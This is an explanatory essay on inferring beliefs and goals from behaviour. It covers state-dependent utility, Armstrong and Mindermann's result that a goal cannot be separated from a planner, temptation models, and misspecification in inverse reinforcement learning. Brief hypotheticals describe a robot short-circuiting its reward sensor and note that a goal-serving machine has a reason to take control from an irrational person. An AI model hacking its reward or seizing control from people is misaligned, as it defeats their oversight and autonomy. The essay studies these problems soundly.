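But suppose she takes taxis in the rain and is always short of cash on wet days, so money is worth nine times as much to her then. If *p* is 0.1, the equation again gives *c* = 0.5. The observer would conclude that *p* is 0.5 and *L* is 4, when *p* is really 0.1 and *L* is 20. The bet has the same flaw as the umbrella, because its price depends on the product of a probability and a value.

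Economists call someone's utility state-dependent when how much they value a thing depends on how the world turns out. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) lists insurance, legal judgments, house purchases and medical decisions among the settings where utility depends on the state and researchers typically want to know people's beliefs. Someone deciding whether to buy flood insurance, for example, may need money far more after a flood than before it.

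### The surgeon who bets on his wife's operation

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the betting method its classic form in 1954. He proved that if a person's choices among bets satisfy certain conditions, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. The economist Robert Aumann raised a difficulty in a 1971 letter to Savage, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Aumann's example was a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation, and whose life will be very different if she dies.

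In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) makes the man, Mr Smith, a surgeon, so his wife has good reason to want his opinion of her chances. A decision theorist lets him bet on success or failure. If she lives, the value of money to him equals its amount. Baccelli then considers four ways he might react to her death.

- If he would become cautious, so that £100 is worth only 10 to him and £9 is worth 3, his bets contradict each other. Suppose he gives failure a 50% chance. With a prize of £100, he would sooner bet on some event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of £9, he would sooner bet on failure.
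- If he would renounce worldly things and regard money as a burden, he prefers a bet that can never pay out to one that pays if the operation fails. Taken at face value, this means that he considers failure less likely than the impossible.
- If nothing would matter to him any more, he places no value on winnings he would collect after her death. His bets look like those of a man who is certain that she will live, even if he thinks her chances are even.
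- If he would carry on but enjoy everything half as much, his bets look perfectly normal. By Savage's method they imply a two-thirds chance of success, when he in fact believes that it is a half.

The cautious husband and the ascetic violate Savage's conditions, so the decision theorist can at least tell that something is wrong. The other two satisfy every condition, and the method assigns Mr Smith a definite belief that he doesn't hold.

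The reason is simple arithmetic. A bet that pays *f*(*s*) in each state *s* is worth

Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*s*, *f*(*s*)), summing over the possible states.

The economist Edi Karni has repeatedly pointed out that the ranking of bets doesn't change if an observer multiplies the probability of each state by any positive number, divides the utilities in that state by the same number, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows that when there are two states, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 can fit the same choices if it is paired with the right utility function. Savage's probabilities are unique only because his method pairs them with a utility function that is the same in every state. Baccelli finds that only one conclusion about beliefs is safe without this assumption, namely that a person who cares how a bet turns out in some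 event must give that event some chance of happening.

Savage replied to Aumann by describing the outcomes more finely, as was done with Sen's cake slices. On this view, Mr Smith is choosing among outcomes such as "£50 and the operation has failed", rather than sums of money, and he can value each outcome however he likes. Baccelli objects that the method then needs Mr Smith's preferences over bets that could not exist, such as one that yields "£50 and the operation has succeeded" whether or not the operation succeeds.

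Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, allowed utility to vary with the state and still tried to determine both utility and probability. In the version of their approach that Baccelli explains, Mr Smith also ranks imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities, such as a 50% chance of "£50 and she lives" and a 50% chance of "£80 and she dies". His own opinion of her chances doesn't affect these rankings, so they reveal only his utilities. For the husband who would enjoy everything half as much if she died, the rankings show that money counts half as much in that case. His real bets give success twice the weight of failure, so correcting for the lower value of money shows that he considers the two equally likely.

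The lotteries reveal less about the husband to whom nothing would matter if his wife died. They show that his indifference comes from his wants and not from certainty that she will live, but they don't show how likely he thinks she is to live.

It would be a stretch to call these answers choices. A person acts on the beliefs he has, so he can never choose between a lottery in which his wife probably lives and one in which she probably dies. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution has to go beyond choice, and Dreze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, likewise turn to hypothetical preferences, because choices in which the person can't influence events don't identify the probabilities. (If he could influence them, his efforts would be further evidence, but Mr Smith isn't operating.)

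### Generous offers and the case for asking

Beliefs about other people cause the same problem, as experiments with the ultimatum game show. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide £10. If the other player accepts, they divide it that way. Otherwise neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half or nearly half, and many readers of these experiments have taken the offers as evidence that people care about fairness.

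In *Identification of Decision Rules in Experiments on Simple Games of Proposal and Response* (2002), the economist Charles Manski examined what researchers can infer from the offers. A proposer who cares only about money may also offer half, if he expects lower offers to be refused. Suppose he thinks an offer of £5 is sure to be accepted, £4 has an 80% chance, and £3 has a 60% chance. He then expects to keep £5, £4.80 and £4.20 respectively, so he offers £5. A proposer who is certain the other player will accept anything, but thinks it wrong to take more than half, makes the same offer.

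A researcher could fill the gap by assuming that proposers know how often players refuse each offer. This is the perfect-expectations assumption that Magnac and Thesmar called strong, and it is a lot to assume of first-time players. Another way is to remove the other player's power to refuse. When Robert Forsythe and colleagues did this in the early 1990s, offers fell but many people still gave something, which suggests that both motives influenced the offers.

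In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Manski recommended asking people to state their expectations as percentages. Economists had long avoided such questions because they distrusted what people say about themselves. But without the answers, economists had to assume what people expected, and a wrong assumption led to wrong conclusions about preferences. Students who leave school early, for example, may dislike studying or may underestimate what a degree would earn them. Manski reviewed surveys that had asked people how likely events in their own lives were, such as losing a job, and found that most respondents were willing to answer and gave reasonable percentages.

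Answers can be careless or dishonest. Experimenters often deal with this by paying people for the accuracy of their stated probabilities, but a payment that depends on what happens is a bet. Baccelli points out that state-dependent utility causes problems for these payment schemes too. If Mr Smith were paid for accuracy, he would have reason to overstate the chance of success, because the money is worth more to him in that case, so his unpaid answer might be better evidence of what he believes.

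### When behaviour looks Bayesian

Psychologists and neuroscientists often explain behaviour with a Bayesian model, in which a person starts with a prior (the probabilities she assigns before seeing the evidence), updates it as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Even if such a model fits well, its prior and loss may not match what she believes and cares about.

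In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved the complete class theorem: under fairly general conditions, every admissible decision rule is the best one for some prior, or a limit of such rules. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. So any behaviour that isn't plainly wasteful will fit a Bayesian model with some prior, and finding one that fits is weak evidence that the person reasons in that way. Many combinations of prior and losses also fit the same behaviour, because raising the losses in one state and lowering its prior probability to match leaves the best rule unchanged.

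Suppose the commuter's evidence about rain varies from day to day, and one morning she hears a forecast that comes 0.4 times as often before wet days as before dry ones. If her prior for rain was 0.5, it falls to 0.29, and with *L* = 4 she still takes the umbrella. If her prior was 0.1, it falls to 0.043, and with *L* = 20 she leaves it at home. Her choice now separates two explanations that her choice on one ordinary morning could not. But a prior of 0.1 with *L* = 28 predicts the same choice as the first explanation after every forecast, because under both she takes the umbrella whenever the forecast comes more than a third as often before wet days as before dry ones. The observer can still identify only a product, but it is now the prior odds of rain times *L* − 1, which is what the umbrella saves her when it rains.

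Inverse rational control is meant to infer beliefs and rewards together from long sequences of behaviour. Zhengwei Wu, Xaq Pitkow and colleagues presented it in *Rational Thoughts in Neural Codes* (2020). They assume that an agent acts rationally given its beliefs, but that its beliefs about how its world works may be wrong. For each candidate combination of beliefs and rewards, they compute how such an agent would update its beliefs and act. They then look for the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable. They tried the method on an artificial neural network that they had trained to forage for food in boxes, in a task where the forager can't directly see when food appears and checking a box carries a penalty.

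A simplified forager shows where the extra information comes from. Suppose it checks a box as soon as the expected food is worth the effort, and it checks after 10 seconds. It may believe that food arrives quickly, at a rate of 0.1 per second, and find checking hard, with the effort equal to 63% of the food's value. Or it may believe that food arrives slowly, at 0.02 per second, and find checking easy, with the effort equal to 18% of that value. Both explanations fit the 10-second wait. If the experimenter doubles the portions, the wait should fall to 3.8 seconds under the first explanation and 4.75 seconds under the second.

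A wait of 4.75 seconds would favour the second explanation only if twice as much food is worth twice as much to the forager. If a double portion is worth only about 1.7 times a single one, the first explanation also predicts 4.75 seconds. Wu and colleagues' method also depends on assumptions, because the researchers have to specify in advance what kinds of beliefs and rewards the agent could have, leaving only some numbers to estimate. They also have to assume that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and plans well given what it believes and wants. If an animal learned slowly or checked boxes out of habit, the method would infer beliefs and rewards that the animal doesn't have.

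## Can choices separate what someone wants from the mistakes they make?

Choices can separate wants from mistakes only if the observer adds an assumption about what counts as a mistake. A woman who goes to the gym with a sore knee may care more about her training than about her knee, or she may care more about her knee and go only because she has already paid for the month. The methods described so far rule out the second explanation by assuming a rational or noisily rational planner. But many human errors are systematic, so the planner is also unknown.

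### Any goal fits under some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming anything about the planner. They suppose that the observer knows how the environment works and knows the woman's complete policy, and so can already predict everything she will do. The remaining task is to split the policy π into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. A planner here is a function that takes in a reward function and gives back a policy, so a pair fits if

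*p*(*R*) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that returns the policy whatever reward function it receives. For example, the unwavering woman, who always goes to the gym and stays there, might hate everything about it. A planner that always outputs going to the gym and staying there, regardless of what she wants, would still predict her behaviour perfectly, and would do so equally well if she loved the gym.

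They also prove, conversely, that any planner able to produce the observed policy will do so under some reward function. An observer who settles on the wrong planner will therefore still find a reward function that fits the behaviour, and can't detect the mistake from the fit.

Watching the woman in more environments wouldn't separate her wants from her mistakes, because a planner that ignores her wants can reproduce her choices in all of them. If we knew she was perfectly rational, her choices in enough different environments would determine her reward function, apart from its scale and an added constant.

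### Three explanations that fit anyone

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that an observer can construct from any policy, without learning anything about the person. They call these pairs degenerate. For the same woman, the rewards are:

| Planner | At home, go to the gym | At home, stay | At the gym, stay | At the gym, go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: acts the same whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
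| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, the woman wants nothing and goes to the gym automatically. In the second, as in the earlier explanation, she wants to do exactly what she does. In the third, she dislikes everything she does and always picks the option she dislikes more.

These explanations also give crude accounts of her mistakes. In the first two she never makes a mistake, and in the third every choice is a mistake that loses her one point. None of them describes someone who mostly does what is good for her but, because she has paid, goes even when her knee is sore.

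### How much a helper could lose

Suppose a household robot chooses where the woman spends each of the next ten days, aiming to serve her goal. It is considering two reward functions, each of which fits her past behaviour under some planner. One gives her a point for each day at the gym and nothing for a day at home, and the other does the reverse. With *k* days at the gym, she loses 10 − *k* points if the first is right and *k* points if the second is. The larger of these losses is always at least 5. If the robot splits the days evenly, she loses exactly 5 points either way, but if it follows one guess throughout, she could lose all 10.

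Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved the general version. Every reward function *R* with values between 0 and 1 has a mirror image, 1 − *R*. Over *t* days, a policy that earns *G* under *R* earns *t* − *G* under the mirror image. Let *M* be the most that any policy could earn under *R* and *m* the least, so the most that any policy could earn under the mirror image is *t* − *m*. The policy's regret, the value lost by not acting on the true reward, is then

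- *M* − *G* if *R* is the true reward;
- (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m* if the mirror image is.

The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, the largest possible regret under *R*, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Applying this to the reward function with the widest gap between *M* and *m* gives the theorem that, whatever the robot does, its worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible under any reward function.

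Everitt and colleagues were studying robots with faulty reward signals. In one of their examples, a robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. If every kind of fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower's reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is genuine, or the other way round. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to goal inference by putting the planner in the place of the fault. (A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted their paper, thought this step added little and advised them to emphasise their results on simplicity instead.)

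Everitt and colleagues say the theorem isn't surprising, because if any fault is possible, the signal has no connection with the true reward. The theorem also covers only the worst case, and a robot that guessed the woman's goal correctly would lose nothing. But ruling out a few candidate goals wouldn't be enough to avoid the bound. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar one for sets that omit some reward functions but still contain enough of them.

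### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that the three degenerate pairs are not ruled out even if the observer prefers simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Results like this usually matter much less once the observer applies that principle, and the pairs look like the kind of contrived explanation it would rule out.

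They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Their argument has two steps:

1. Every pair that fits contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with one short extra instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
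2. The degenerate pairs add very little to the policy. The first adds "ignore the rewards and do this", and the second adds "one point for doing this" and an instruction to pick the action with the most points. The third adds two minus signs to the second.

The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest that fit, or very close to them.

A similar argument applies to the opposite of any goal. For every planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that reverses the sign of the rewards it receives and then does what *p* would do. If (*p*, *R*) fits the policy, so does (−*p*, −*R*), because the two reversals cancel. Suppose an observer correctly concludes that the woman values her health and pursues it well, except when she has paid in advance. An almost equally short account, in which she values ill health and is very bad at achieving it, fits her choices just as well.

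Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting the time a program takes to run doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair, whose planner is trivial. The indifferent pair remains possible if only the reward's complexity is limited, because its reward is zero everywhere. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but an observer could then meet the requirement by using the indifferent pair for some situations and the greedy pair for the rest.

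### What is proved and what is argued

The proofs about simplicity depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single symbol "0" could stand for the correct account of the woman, making that account the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one in which steps such as "ignore the rewards" and "reverse the sign" take little code. That assumption leads almost directly to the conclusion that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. It is plausible for the languages that programmers use, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

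They don't prove that the correct pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. This is their Conjecture 9, and they give three arguments for it:

- A realistic account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for various goods. The account would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
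- Judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person, depending on the order of the questions. Choosing one set of judgements therefore adds information that the policy doesn't contain.
- People have tried for a very long time to find a simple rule for separating wants from errors, and they have failed.

These arguments don't rule out the possibility that the correct pair is very complex but still the simplest way to generate the policy, since human behaviour is very complex too. Physics also has degenerate explanations, such as an empty starting state plus a law that lists everything that ever happens. Physicists don't worry about this explanation because they expect the real laws to generate the same history from a much shorter description. If wants and biases are likewise the shortest description of human behaviour, the correct pair is the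 simplest, and the degenerate pairs are slightly more complex because they have to include the policy.

The best reply is that the correct pair determines both what the woman does and how far each of her choices falls short of what she wants. Describing both takes more code than describing her behaviour alone, unless some short rule derives the shortfalls from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a rule, so the conjecture is plausible but unproven.

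Small differences in length can matter a lot. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of code halves an explanation's initial probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. A preference for simplicity practically rules out the correct pair if it is 100 bits longer than a degenerate one, but may be enough to identify it if it is 20 bits shorter. The same NeurIPS reviewer raised a similar concern about an earlier draft, in which how impressive one theorem was depended on the size of an unspecified constant.

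Even if a goal took a few bits less to write as a program than its opposite, that would be poor evidence that the person holds it. Some engineers write programs that maximise rewards and others write programs that minimise costs, so the difference might reflect only which convention is shorter to write in the chosen programming language.

### More data and weaker assumptions

Perhaps the observer should look at more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this using a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, meaning that she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that she will probably lose.

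Alice calls either way, but the two procedures differ. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Someone who could read Alice's thinking as a program could therefore tell whether she wanted to win or lose, provided that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really was her estimate of that chance. Brains have no such labels, so an observer with a perfect brain scan would still need a rule for classifying activity as a want, a belief or an error. But a scan might reveal wants that a person never acts on, which no record of behaviour could.

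The observer could also ask the woman, and she might say "I know I shouldn't go with this knee". But speaking is also something she does, so her answer is part of her policy, and a planner that ignores what she wants can produce the same answer. To treat it as evidence, the observer has to assume, as most people would, that she is sincere and knows herself reasonably well.

More behavioural data can't show which choices are mistakes, even in principle. Suppose we had a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences, and a computer powerful enough to search it. The table would allow perfect prediction and perfect imitation. But to help the person do better than she does now, a machine would also need a description of her errors, so that it could determine where to depart from what she does. It couldn't get that description by improving its predictions,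 which are already perfect. A simple description such as "right, apart from occasional slips" may be good enough for driving across town, but nobody has an adequate one for designing a city or running a company.

Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that existing methods perform well enough without recovering the true reward. The objection is fair for machines that copy a skilled demonstrator, since copying doesn't require separating what the demonstrator wants from the mistakes they make. It is weaker when the machine is supposed to improve on the demonstrator.

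Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". There are many possible assumptions between noisy rationality, which is too strong because it leaves no room for systematic bias, and simplicity alone, which is too weak. For example, a program can start from a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit a biased chooser.

### Catching a mistake with a coin

The economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* that choices can reveal both mistakes and preferences if the observer starts with a situation where the preferences are obvious.

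Suppose a fair coin has come up heads six times in a row, and a woman can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads gives her a 55% chance of winning a dollar, and a correct bet on tails gives her a 45% chance. She bets on tails, so her overall chance of winning is 22.5% instead of 27.5%. Assume only that she prefers a higher chance of winning the dollar and that its value to her doesn't depend on how the coin lands. Then she must think tails has a probability of at least 55%, which is a mistake because the coin is fair. If she also bets on heads after six tails, the mistake is probably the gambler's fallacy, the belief that the other side is "due".

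The observer can now use the mistake to learn what she wants in other choices. After six heads, she chooses to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, rather than the reverse. After six tails, she makes the opposite choice. Since she expects the run to end, she is choosing the bet she thinks is more likely to give her blueberries, so she must prefer them. Her choices reveal this preference even though they don't improve her chance of getting blueberries, which is one half with either bet.

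Her choices could still be rational if she enjoys betting on change, but then her choice of berries would be no evidence of which she prefers. Kőszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky", but they accept that a model of this kind can always reproduce the behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also implies. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the value of money doesn't depend on the event. That assumption failed for Mr Smith and his wife's operation, but it is much safer for a coin toss.

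The method is harder to apply without an objective probability to compare with. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, discuss an experiment in which heroin addicts stated what they would pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently taken a dose offered significantly less than those who were craving one, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that even experienced addicts underestimate cravings they don't currently feel. That seems likely, but the offers alone show only that at least one group was wrong, and the craving addicts might have been overestimating instead.

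### Welfare without a theory of mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid deciding which choices are mistakes. They define what is better for a person by what she chooses, without making any claim about her underlying goals. Roughly, *x* is better than *y* for her if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

Suppose that on Sunday the woman would choose a Monday morning class over a lie-in, but on Monday morning she would choose the lie-in. Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of choosing as an "ancillary condition", something that affects her choice but that a planner choosing for her shouldn't count as part of the outcome. She has chosen each option over the other, so neither is better by their rule. Some people would trust the Sunday choice because she made it away from temptation, while others would trust the Monday choice because only then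 could she feel what the lie-in was worth. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice alone can't settle which choice to trust.

They also explain the problem with removing the conflict by redescribing the options, for example as "a class chosen by her on Sunday" and "a class chosen by her on Monday". If someone else then had to choose for her, the options would become "a class chosen by someone else", which she has never faced, so her own choices would offer no guidance.

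The rule is cautious and never produces circular rankings. But if someone always makes the same mistake, the rule treats it as what is best for her. If the woman always went to the gym with a sore knee, going would be better for her by definition. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude some choices, such as those made when the situation confused or manipulated the chooser, but the analyst needs a reason to exclude them. Their starting point, that choices deserve respect simply because they are choices, is itself a view about what matters.

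### Temptation and menus

Even a person who makes no mistakes may not reveal what would be good for her, because she may care about which options she has as well as which one she gets. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled temptation in this way. Each item *x* has a commitment utility *c*(*x*), its value when there is no alternative, and a temptation utility *t*(*x*). From a menu, the person picks the item with the highest *c* + *t*. The value of having the menu *A* is

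*U*(*A*) = max [*c*(*x*) + *t*(*x*)] − max *t*(*x*), with both maxima over the items on *A*.

Here are two diners who order the same food:

| | First diner | Second diner |
|---|---|---|
| Salad: *c*, *t* | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Cake: *c*, *t* | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| *c* + *t* for salad and for cake | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Value of a menu with only salad | 3 | 1 |
| Value of a menu with both | 1 | 2 |

Both order cake whenever it is available. The first would be better off in a restaurant that doesn't serve it, and the second would be worse off there. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, proves that for any record of choices from menus, another person of this type could make the same choices but have exactly the opposite commitment preferences. The proof reverses the ranking of *c* and adjusts *t* so that their sum stays the same. A robot that saw someone eat biscuits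 from the back of the cupboard might try to help by putting them on the kitchen table, even though she had hidden them to avoid eating them.

Milli proposes asking people to compare menus before they are tempted. The first diner, asked at home, would choose the restaurant with only salad, and the second would choose the one with both. From how each diner ranks the menus "salad", "cake" and "both", an observer can work out which item she would order and which tempts her more. With *n* items there are about 2ⁿ possible menus, but Milli shows that a number of comparisons proportional to *n*² log *n* is enough to rank them all. This works if people foresee their temptations and are free of them when they choose the menu.

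When those conditions fail, choices between menus may not reveal temptation. Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who would be happier without sweets in the house but would feel weak if she banned them herself. She always keeps the option of eating them, so her choices between menus match those of a person who isn't tempted at all. They would also match those of a person who wrongly expects to resist.

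Kőszegi and Rabin give the general reason in *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008). Let *h*(*x*|*X*) be how happy a person is when she picks *x* from the menu *X*. Her choice shows which option on that menu makes her happiest, but adding the same number to the happiness of every option would leave her choice unchanged. Her choices therefore leave one number undetermined for each menu, much as they did for each state in the gym example. In their extreme case, a person always chooses cake over a painful death, yet would be happiest if someone imposed the death on her and left her no way to avoid it. Letting her choose between menus can't rule this out, because any such choice gives her a way to avoid the death.

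Nobody believes that anyone is like this. Economists rule it out by assuming that how good an outcome is doesn't depend on the alternatives. The assumption is usually harmless, but it comes from common sense, not from anyone's choices.

### Normative assumptions and Hume's gap

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for such added assumptions about what counts as a want or a mistake. Behaviour alone can't supply them. Examples are "she prefers more money to less, however the coin lands" and "choices made at a distance from temptation are better guides to what someone wants". Because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share many of these assumptions.

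They present their result as an instance of a problem that the philosopher David Hume described in the eighteenth century: statements about what is the case don't imply a statement about what ought to be unless the premises already include an "ought". In their result, the policy is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The comparison isn't exact, since "she wants to be healthy" seems to describe the woman rather than recommend anything. But calling her trip to the gym a mistake means that she fell short of some standard, and her behaviour doesn't determine which standard applies.

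The choice of standard also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose a woman buys a product after seeing an advertisement. The advertisement may have changed what she wants while she stayed rational, or it may have pushed her into an error while her wants stayed the same. Her purchase fits both accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a machine overrides a person's goals when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves those goals badly. By this definition, only the second account could count as overriding her goals. They also note the uncomfortable consequence that a machine that serves an irrational person's goals as well as possible has a reason to take control away from that person.

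One way to choose a standard is to let people judge their own choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), people first said which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider. Many changed their choices to follow the rule, which suggests that they saw the original choices as mistakes. This interpretation assumes that people's second thoughts are better than their first. In the 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about lotteries, then argued for one of the answers, and some people changed their minds.

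## How wrong is the inferred goal when the assumed model of the chooser is wrong?

The inferred goal can be almost right or the exact opposite of the true one, depending on how the behavioural model is wrong. If the observer misjudges only how noisy a person's choices are, the inferred rewards are too large or too small but otherwise correct. If the person makes a systematic error that the model leaves out, the observer can mistake the error for a preference.

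Some misspecification is unavoidable. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. Most methods instead assume some form of noisy rationality, and researchers can detect differences between data from people and data simulated on that assumption. The practical question is whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct goal.

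### A procrastinator who seems not to care

Suppose the woman has ten days to fill in a form that renews her gym membership. She loses 2 units to tedium on the day she does it. The membership starts after the deadline and is worth 6 units to her. She is biased towards the present, so she counts anything later than today at half its value.

Each morning, filling in the form today is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to her. Filling it in tomorrow seems worth 3 − 1 = 2, because tomorrow's tedium also counts half. So she puts it off, expecting to do it the next day. On the tenth day she can't put it off any longer, so she fills it in.

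Now suppose an observer assumes that she is noisily rational, with λ = 1 and no discounting. He considers two possibilities equally likely at the start: the membership is worth 6 to her, or it is worth nothing. Let *G* be the value of the membership minus the tedium, which is 4 in the first case and −2 in the second. She can fill in the form on any of ten days or never, and the model makes each of these eleven courses of action likely in proportion to the exponential of its total reward. The probability that she waits for at least nine days is therefore

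(exp(*G*) + 1) / (10 exp(*G*) + 1).

Under the observer's model, the probability that she leaves the form blank for nine days is 0.10 if she wants the membership and 0.48 if she doesn't. After nine days, he is therefore 83% confident that she doesn't want it. A machine built to help her that used the same model might throw the form away the evening before she would have filled it in.

When she fills in the form on the tenth day, the observer's confidence that she wants the membership rises only to 63%. An observer who knew about her bias would have learned nothing from the nine days of waiting, since she would have waited whatever the membership was worth. That observer would then have ruled out a worthless membership when she filled in the form. If the form had no deadline, she would put it off forever, and an observer who assumed noisy rationality and a discount factor below 1 would become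 increasingly certain that she didn't want to renew.

### Good predictions can hide a wrong goal

A model with the wrong goal can predict better than one that is nearly right. Suppose a woman does dull exercises every morning for 49 days so that she can run a race on the fiftieth. A model in which she enjoys the exercises for their own sake is right on 49 of the 50 days, or 98%. A model that includes the race but mispredicts two of her mornings is right on 96%. Choosing between these models by predictive accuracy would therefore select the wrong goal. When a plan is longer, a smaller share of the record shows its purpose.

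That share may also be missing from the data. A fitness app might record all of a runner's exercises but miss the race because she left her phone at home. Many datasets contain short records of many people instead of a long record of each person. If two people in such a dataset act differently, they may want different things or be at different stages of the same plan.

Someone also has to decide which recorded movements are choices. If a cyclist flinches at a loud noise and swerves into the road, few people would conclude that she prefers the middle of the road. But software that labels every movement a choice would treat the swerve as evidence of what she wants.

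### Which errors can a behavioural model tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who has unlimited data but assumes one behavioural model while the person follows another. The observer finds a reward function that would produce the person's policy under the assumed model. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions under which this reward function always has the same best policies as the true one, and conditions under which it always ranks all policies in the same order.

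| Model the observer assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong noise level only |
| Noisily rational | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong noise level only |

The Boltzmann-rational model does best because it assumes that the most frequent action in each situation is the best one. If the person does choose the best action most often, the observer finds the best policy even if the model gets the exact frequencies wrong. This assumption fails for the woman who never renews her membership, because the action she takes most often is a mistake. Many documented psychological biases could cause such mistakes.

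Assuming the wrong noise level is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of policies. It only rescales the inferred rewards, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

### A wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transitions. They found the result about discounting "quite surprising", since researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and often can't check it afterwards. The discounting result follows from potential shaping, because rewards that cancel out at one discount factor don't cancel out at another.

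Take the woman for whom the gym is worth 0, who enjoys the outing and is indifferent once she arrives. Suppose her true discount factor is 0.5, but an observer assumes 0.9 and settles on the reward function that makes the gym worth 10. It fits her choices exactly. A helper then uses these rewards to plan for her, this time with the correct discount factor of 0.5:

| Plan for two days | Value under the inferred rewards | Value under the true rewards |
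|---|---|---|
| Go to the gym, then home | −4.57 | −0.57 |
| Stay at home | −2.41 | −2.41 |

The helper keeps her at home, although she would rather go out. Under the inferred rewards, she hates setting off and loves coming back. The two cancel out if the next day counts 90% as much as today, but not if it counts half as much.

If the true discount factor were 0.89, the helper would make this mistake only if the inferred value of the gym were above about 220. This fits a caveat from Skalse and Abate. Their result requires the best policies to match exactly, and they expect a nearly correct discount factor to give similar policies. But the example also shows that a tiny error in the discount factor can do great harm if the observer is free to choose extreme rewards.

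In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how large the errors in the inferred reward can be when the assumed model of the chooser is wrong. Their measure of distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when both rank all policies the same way, so it ignores differences in scale, for example. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

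### When do small errors stay small?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one result that is just as discouraging and another that is more hopeful.

The discouraging result concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, Hong and colleagues construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but leads the observer to a badly wrong inference. She differs from the model only if her true goal is the one the observer will miss, and then only in being unusually likely to take the recorded actions. The affected range around each action can be so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes. But all the observer's data come from those ranges, and the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

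Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and doubt that it would occur in practice. That seems right, because a real bias would have to affect exactly the actions that someone later happened to record.

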